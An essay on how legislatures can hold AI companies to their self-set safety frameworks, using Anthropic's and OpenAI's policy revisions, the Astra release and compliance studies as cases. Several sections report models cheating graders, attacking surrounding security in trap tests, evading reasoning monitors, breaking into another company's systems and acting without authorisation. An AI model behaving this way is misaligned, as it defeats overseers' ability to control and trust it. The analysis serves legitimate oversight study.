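# How Legislatures Oversee the Safety Commitments AI Companies Set for Themselves

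## Companies' safety promises and the powers of a legislature

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others each have a document, usually called a safety framework, that states which dangers the company tests for, the level of dangerous ability at which it will act, and what it will then do. These are self-set commitments, because the company decides what goes into them and can change them. The company also chooses its own performance measures, which are the numbers, grades or milestones it uses to report how far it has kept its promises. In legislative oversight of these commitments, a parliament, congress or city council questions a company about its promises, compares the company's reports with other evidence, and decides whether to leave the promises as they are or replace them with law.

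Legislators have had little part in making companies' safety promises. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump hosted a White House lunch for the heads of the largest technology companies, and six executives signed a voluntary safety accord with him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, attended. According to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026), Johnson described the accord as voluntary, and he and Trump talked with the executives about the rapid spread of data centres.

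If one of those companies later skips a safety test it promised to run, it can argue about what the promise meant, because it wrote the promise. It also measures its own compliance, and outsiders may hear of the lapse only if the company reports it. A transport minister would have to explain to parliament why the railways missed a safety target, but no minister has to answer for the AI company.

### What counts as accountability

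*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a relationship that lacks one of these parts is not accountability, though it may still be useful as something else, such as transparency or consultation. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because people use the word for almost anything good about an institution, and critics of the European Union kept complaining of accountability deficits without an agreed way to tell whether one existed.

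He had public bodies in mind, so applying the test to a private company stretches it a little. That seems fair, since the definition doesn't require the actor to be a ministry. Here, the actor is an AI company and the forum is a parliament.

A company's obligation to report is weak where no law requires it, because the company reports by choice. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose a duty on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. He is more doubtful about accounts that organisations give to society at large out of a sense of moral duty, because these often lack the possibility of judgement and sanction.

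Publishing the report on the company's website doesn't help much either. Under the definition, an explanation has to go to a particular forum, and publication alone doesn't oblige any body to scrutinise the report. A parliament becomes the forum only when a committee takes up the report and sends the company questions about it.

Those questions can be of two kinds, and much of the argument about AI oversight depends on the difference. A committee can ask whether the company ran the tests it promised and what the results were. This is performance-based accountability, which means answering for whether one met stated targets. But Bovens also lets the forum challenge the legitimacy of the conduct itself, so a committee can ask why the company chose that target, who agreed to the risk that remains, and whether it should be building the system at all. This is political accountability, which means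 answering to elected representatives who may dispute the aims as well as the results. A company can do well on performance-based accountability without ever facing political accountability.

A committee can then approve, criticise or condemn without any special legal power over the company, but it needs evidence, and the company holds most of that.

Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability. Some scholars leave them out and consider an actor accountable once it has reported and debated, but I think the AI case supports Bovens.

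A legislature can hold an AI company to account only if the company could face a sanction, even if no one ever imposes it. A company that expects no legislation, regulatory action or bad press to follow a hearing can treat it as a briefing and disclose only what it chooses.

The consequences can take forms other than fines. For Bovens, having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be enough, and he cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism. Someone other than the forum can also impose the consequences. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste that they have no power to stop, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. A parliament without direct authority over an AI company could work in a similar way, by giving a regulator, a court or the company's customers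 a reason to act.

A legislature must also decide whom to question. Many people contribute to what a large organisation does, and outsiders can rarely tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or it can make the person at the top answer for everyone below. A committee that summons a chief executive takes the second approach. The chief executive has the authority to promise changes but may not know why a team judged a particular test result acceptable.

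### The chain of delegation, and a company outside it

In a democracy, accountability normally follows a chain of delegation in reverse. Voters delegate authority to representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives delegate most of it to a cabinet of ministers, who delegate much of it to civil servants and agencies. The agencies then answer to the ministers, the ministers to parliament, and the representatives to the voters at the next election.

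The US cabinet does not depend on a majority in Congress, but Congress still has strong powers over federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their staff, counts annual spending decisions among the most effective. Subcommittees question agency heads at annual budget hearings. Many programmes lapse unless Congress renews them, and Congress can cut funding for those that don't work. The Senate must also consent to senior appointments, and many laws require agencies to report to Congress, either at fixed intervals or after particular events.

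Almost none of these powers apply to an AI developer. Its funding comes from investors and customers, its board appoints its head, and it doesn't need periodic reauthorization. A company that sells services to the government is a partial exception, because Congress watches how agencies use contractors, but that oversight covers the contract and not the models the company trains in its own data centres.

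The more basic difference is in the standard legislators apply. Lee Hamilton, a former member of the House, said the purpose of oversight is to "determine what happens after a law is passed", but there may be no law behind a commitment a company sets for itself. Legislators who check whether a company followed its safety framework are holding it to a standard the company chose, which may differ a good deal from the one they would have chosen.

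Still, a forum does not have to be the body that delegated the power. Courts, for example, judge officials they never appointed. Bovens makes this point about public institutions, and it also holds for companies. A parliament can call an AI developer to account without having delegated any power to it, but only by using the powers it holds over everyone.

The power to legislate is the greatest of these powers. A legislature can write a company's promise into law, replace it with a stricter rule, or create a regulator. Its other powers are effective mostly because of this one, since a company has a reason to answer questions properly if it believes legislation might follow.

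A legislature can also investigate through hearings, sworn depositions and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service wrote its oversight manual mainly with the executive branch in mind, but considers the lessons generally applicable to private companies as well. Congress can investigate only for a legislative purpose. An inquiry into AI safety promises should pass that test easily, since Congress has yet to decide whether to replace the promises with law.

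A legislature can also influence companies indirectly by funding public bodies that know enough to check their claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, though only with the developers' consent. In the US, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. An audit office can tell legislators whether an agency is supervising AI companies competently, which is different from testing a model.

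Finally, a legislature can publish what it finds. Woodrow Wilson, writing in 1885, ranked the informing function of Congress above even its lawmaking. John Stuart Mill had argued in 1861 that a representative assembly should publicize the government's acts and compel a full justification of any that someone finds questionable. Both were writing about governments, but publicity may also work on companies, because they need customers, staff and investors. It works best where the facts are easy to grasp. The press will report that a company broke its promise, but probably not that it changed how it calculates a risk score.

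### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have little time and may not use these powers. The standard account of how they choose when to use them comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In it, McCubbins and Schwartz responded to the complaint that Congress neglected its duty to watch the federal agencies, arguing that critics were looking for only one kind of oversight.

In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency actions on its own initiative, for example in annual budget hearings, to find and discourage violations of its goals. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Legislators then focus on the problems raised in those complaints.

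The main argument for alarms is that they save legislators' time. Patrols spend much of that time on activities where nothing is wrong, and because they check only a sample, they can miss an important violation. With alarms, the people affected by a decision watch for problems, and they can monitor more activities in more depth than a committee could. Alarms also suit members of Congress politically, since members have the most reason to act when a constituent is complaining. On this view, a legislature that seems idle between scandals may be overseeing quite efficiently.

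The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with the 2014 scandal over veterans' hospitals. News outlets and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed a law to address the main findings.

Congress does a great deal of oversight that no complaint set off, which counts against the idea that alarms drive all of it. The people who sound the alarm also have interests of their own. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on later work by McCubbins with Arthur Lupia, points out that they are by definition groups affected by the agency's decisions. Legislators therefore have to ask what a complainant gains from being believed. Congress can also decide whose alarms it hears, by making it easier for some groups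 than for others to reach an agency.

Self-set AI commitments fit the fire-alarm model badly in two further ways. First, the model assumes that a legislature has set up the alarm, but companies set these commitments themselves. Second, federal agencies work under laws that let outsiders challenge their decisions, while a private company's internal safety decisions are closed to outsiders unless a law opens them. Without such a law, legislators depend on what journalists uncover and what employees are willing to risk disclosing.

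Timing is another problem with alarms. They suit harms that have already reached someone able to complain, such as a veteran who can't get an appointment, but the most serious safety promises concern harms that should never happen even once. If a company quietly raises the level of danger at which it will add safeguards, nobody outside has been harmed yet, and perhaps nobody outside knows. The people best placed to notice work for the company. This is a strong reason for some patrolling, even though it is expensive.

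### Three collective pledges

Besides their individual frameworks, the companies have made joint promises on three main occasions, each time to the executive branch of a government.

The first set came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also agreed to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), to share safety findings with one another, and to publish more about what their models can and cannot do. The text did not specify how the results of the attacks would affect a decision to release a model, or whether senior staff had to see them first (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting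 New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, 2023), so a company could keep its promise to test and still release a model regardless of the results.

The White House secured these commitments without a vote in Congress. Legislators were working on the same concerns separately. Two senators, for instance, had proposed a bipartisan bill to examine whether advanced AI could help someone develop biological weapons. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or hinder it, and they questioned how much force the commitments would have without new legislation.

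In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed up, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These commitments went further than those of 2023. Each company undertook to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, to keep its models within them, and potentially to halt development or deployment if it could not.

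The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) objected that such policies are unenforceable and that companies can break them without serious repercussions. The Center, a non-profit group that favours binding law, argued that commercial pressure would wear down even sincere intentions. A reader replied beneath the article that a company that breaks a public promise looks untrustworthy to its own staff and to regulators, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders. The reply has some merit, and these repercussions would count as consequences under Bovens's definition. But courts, regulators, investors and employees would impose them for their own reasons, and none of them is responsible for judging whether the threshold was in the right place.

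National legislatures had no formal part in the Seoul text either. At about the same time, a group of four US senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy after a year of forums with industry experts. The roadmap was a plan for legislation and did not judge any company's conduct. It included proposals for testing and transparency, and for spending at least $32 billion a year on innovation outside defence. Thirteen organisations responded with a joint "shadow report" criticising the senators for failing to regulate the industry adequately.

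The White House accord of September 2026 gives the most detail of the three on checking. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls on its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

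That comes close to a full accountability relationship in Bovens's sense. Managers have to explain themselves to a body that can question them, judge them and, if the rest of the board agrees, dismiss them. But that body is a committee of the company's own directors, and none of the four layers ends in a report to Congress. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but did not name its members or explain its powers.

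Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text allows for its measures to become law or regulation later, and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for standards across the industry.

For now the accord covers only those who signed. Amazon and Microsoft had joined both earlier pledges, but this time Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella came to the White House and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). If Congress had passed the same four layers as a statute, it would have applied to both companies without their signatures.

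## How a safety framework sets, measures and changes its own commitments

The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, which companies do in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, reports in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents.

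A safety framework covers dangers, capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which the company acts) and safeguards. It also covers how the company tests its models, who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and what the company publishes. An amendment clause lets the company change any of this. The company can loosen a commitment in one of these areas without changing the others, so a legislator who reads only the thresholds may miss the change.

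### From the danger to the amendment clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research in fields, including AI itself, where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first issued in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers harmful manipulation of people.

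A framework contains no promise about a danger the company leaves off its list. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company works against hacking in other ways. Cyberattacks are the only area where OpenAI has placed a model at its highest level. A committee comparing the two companies on hacking would find a defined level only at OpenAI.

Thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold is a model that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical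 capability levels.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most elaborate. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI makes two years' progress in one and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, so the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. In a year with two years' progress, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

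In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace level. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and Anthropic reasoned that a level pace gives no strong reason to expect one. That is defensible, but it also means a company could hand much of its research to AI and stay below the threshold. This matters because the threshold also determines when Anthropic must seek outside review and when it might have to delay a model.

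Since October 2024, Anthropic has not fixed in advance which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff instead have to make a case from all the evidence because, the company says, its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. As a result, outsiders can't say ahead of time which result would count as crossing, and even the company may not know. Explaining the latest rewrite of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't show the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

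Companies describe their safeguards with varying precision. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first version it deployed, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around them. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and it applies the same standard during development at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

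Decisions under a safety framework are made by people who work for the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk assessment and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in governing the company. The board and the Trust must also approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. In Bovens's terms, neither company answers to an outside forum at this stage.

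OpenAI publishes a system card, a long document of test results, when it launches a model. Anthropic does too, and every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards as a whole. Anthropic may redact the public version of the Risk Report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions have that effect. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time.

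Under Anthropic's amendment clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and log what it changed. No outside party has to agree to the change or be told of it beforehand. The log lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

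Most of those changes were small, but even small ones can matter to someone checking compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The lapse was trivial, but an agency that missed a statutory deadline would have had to ask the legislature to change it.

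### What replaced the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced its earlier approach with two lists. One contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do. The other contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low, which it does not promise to take alone.

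An appendix to Anthropic's framework still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. That obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have reached the same level and all of them have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, delaying if necessary.

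Anthropic has made no commitment to delay if several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and one of them is careless, which is the situation most likely to worry a legislator. It has said that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so, but this is a statement about its intentions. It also concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether it is in this situation.

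Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that its tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It added that some of the safeguards it might one day need were beyond any single company, citing the research institute RAND's judgment that no one could currently protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state-level attackers. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

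Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He saw flexibility as the basic principle of the new design. GovAI on balance sided with the company, because it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new text and how other companies reacted.

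Much of this dispute is about whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge under pressure. If it would have, outsiders have lost a real constraint on the company rather than just a false assurance. Nobody can test this now, because Anthropic changed the text before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Any legislators who put off a law because the company had promised to stop were relying on a pledge its board could withdraw without notice.

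### Anthropic's grades for its own goals

Since February Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The company calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways past Anthropic's weapons filters better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had compared the two in 24 cases, covering 8 questions about biological weapons on each of 3 generations of filters. The automated system tied with the best human submission in one case and beat it in the other 23, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. The company closed the goal almost three months early. It had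 said in February how it would judge success, and it published figures relevant to that test, though only someone with access to the filters could repeat the comparison.

Other grades need more careful reading, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* makes possible by archiving the original wording. In May, within ten days of the deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security, the company postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on another security goal. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, which included a prototype and an inventory of the controls it would need. The original description also included physical security controls on a matching scale, which Anthropic acknowledged it had not focused on.

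Anthropic had a goal for keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, its published account of how Claude models should behave. The goal was due on 1 October, and the company retired it on 19 October. Anthropic had done much of the work, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The archive lists the goal as "Retired", so a committee would have to compare the goal with the update to see that Anthropic had met part of it and dropped the rest.

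About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. The firm doesn't assess whether the results were good, and no one outside the company assigns the grades in the roadmap.

The Risk Reports rely more on the company's judgement. In each one, Anthropic describes the dangers it considered, its test results and its safeguards, and states how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report where its practice departed from the previous report and which roadmap goals it missed.

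METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed parts of this work with access to unpublished material. In March METR (2026) found the evidence in a separate Anthropic report on sabotage generally clear. But in May METR (2026) did not think the first Risk Report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR was judging the argument, so its finding doesn't show that the risk was high. But a legislator who had read only Anthropic's rating would not have known that a well-informed reviewer found the case for it inadequate.

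Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in August and was 186 pages long. The company raised its risk rating for misaligned systems from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also revised an earlier weapons rating after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had apparently not noticed before. Readers of the first report could not have found that gap.

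Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft left anything out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model noted its conflict of interest, called the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have asked for an outside human review but did not, and he thought it should next time.

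### One model, three scores

Even a precise number depends on a choice of scoring rule. For its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. When METR published this estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to treat cheating. A model cheats when it earns a passing score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks it.

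Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. A treatment between the two gives 71 hours. In working time, the range runs from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks.

Each scoring rule suits a different question. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about underestimating the model might hesitate to do so, since a model that cheats on a long task may also have been able to do it properly. METR did not regard the June figures as robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures cannot be relied on. If a company published only one of the three figures, the result would be real, but a committee would need to know the scoring rule to interpret it.

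### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI compared its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with Sol. Astra went through every stage of a safety framework in four weeks. The process began soon after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published its conclusion the day after reaching it. It also paused internal work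 on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Legislators could read the definition, the conclusion and a list of precautions, but not the test scores or expert assessments behind that conclusion.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also disclosed that OpenAI's monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models could use tools, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the work it watched, which suggests that the company was giving up significant resources for it.

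In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way, so OpenAI was judging Astra under one set of rules while drafting another. There may be good reasons for that, since the incident had exposed weaknesses in the old rules, but the announcement included no draft for outsiders to comment on.

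On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level and gave the evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

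The definition requires success against "many" such systems, and a reader can't tell from this account how many OpenAI considered enough. The company used its discretion to choose the stricter level, so there is little to object to here, but it could also have chosen the less strict one.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. It had also set traps modelled on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI gave no figure that a model had to reach on either measure, so the company still decided for itself what "sufficiently" meant. It also did not name the people who made the decision.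 The public learned only then that OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI published fuller details of its safety testing only in the system card, which came out with Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced hacking features. A legislator could therefore read two days before the release that the model was safe enough to release, but could read the detailed evidence only once Astra was out.

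OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. One of the main safeguards is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that most of these findings came from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. These points are fair, and OpenAI volunteered the problem, but two days earlier it had listed monitoring among the protections that justified release without mentioning that it had become less reliable.

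OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after the launch. The card's change log shows that on 9 September OpenAI clarified how the trap tests related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A committee that relied on the launch-day version would have seen Astra's perfect score without those qualifications.

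### The release OpenAI cancelled

Four weeks after clearing Astra, OpenAI shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because in internal tests the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its newest model because of tests it had chosen and run itself. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own standards even when they disrupt its plans. The tests found a problem with the model's behaviour, which a framework built only around capability thresholds might have missed.

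On 1 September, OpenAI praised Astra for staying within scope, among other qualities, and reported that it was far more likely to do so than Sol. OpenAI did not say how reliable a model had to be to pass. A legislator could learn that one model had met OpenAI's standard and the next had not, but had no published pass mark to compare them against.

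## How well companies keep to their commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest of the joint pledges, so researchers have had the most time to check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%.

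The pledge doesn't define what would count as keeping its eight commitments, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and wrote criteria for each. For example, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if it names such a team and documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

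The scores measure public disclosure. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave no point where they found no adequate document. A company that kept its commitments without publicly documenting them would score badly, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The researchers thought this fair because the companies had publicly supported transparency. The 53% therefore reflects what the companies could demonstrate, and they may have done more.

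The scoring could also be generous. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92.2%. Many passed only because they make no models that produce sound or images. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

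The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Companies have a good reason to keep some security details secret, but each indicator under this commitment was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. They did second worst on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where half scored zero. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse those scores, because a reward scheme is useful only if outsiders know about it.

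The scores also do not show whether signing changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fit the pledge. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest that each company report on its actions six months after signing. The researchers scored the companies in 2025 using evidence from 2024, and the companies have since released many models and rewritten several of their policies.

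### What the frameworks allow outsiders to check

Disclosure is little help if a promise is too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), examines the wording of companies' promises rather than their conduct. It scores 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

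These scores are very low partly because the standard is high. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers describe their criteria as aspirational. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve substantially by copying their competitors.

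A framework's score is also weak evidence of whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong but undocumented practices and overrate one that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it. This is why their ranking differs from others. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same score but Meta only 5%, because it considered more than the framework texts. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the technology company G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

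The main conclusion was that these frameworks are better suited to "internal iteration" than to external accountability. A company can use one to try out ways of managing risk and improve them as it learns. Outsiders have difficulty holding the company to it because it uses phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", often for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

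Some of the vagueness in companies' safety commitments is reasonable, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards a future model will need. But vague wording lets a company decide what it promised after it knows how hard the promise would be to keep.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had to make such a decision in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the High level for cyberattacks, so it treated the model as its first at that level.

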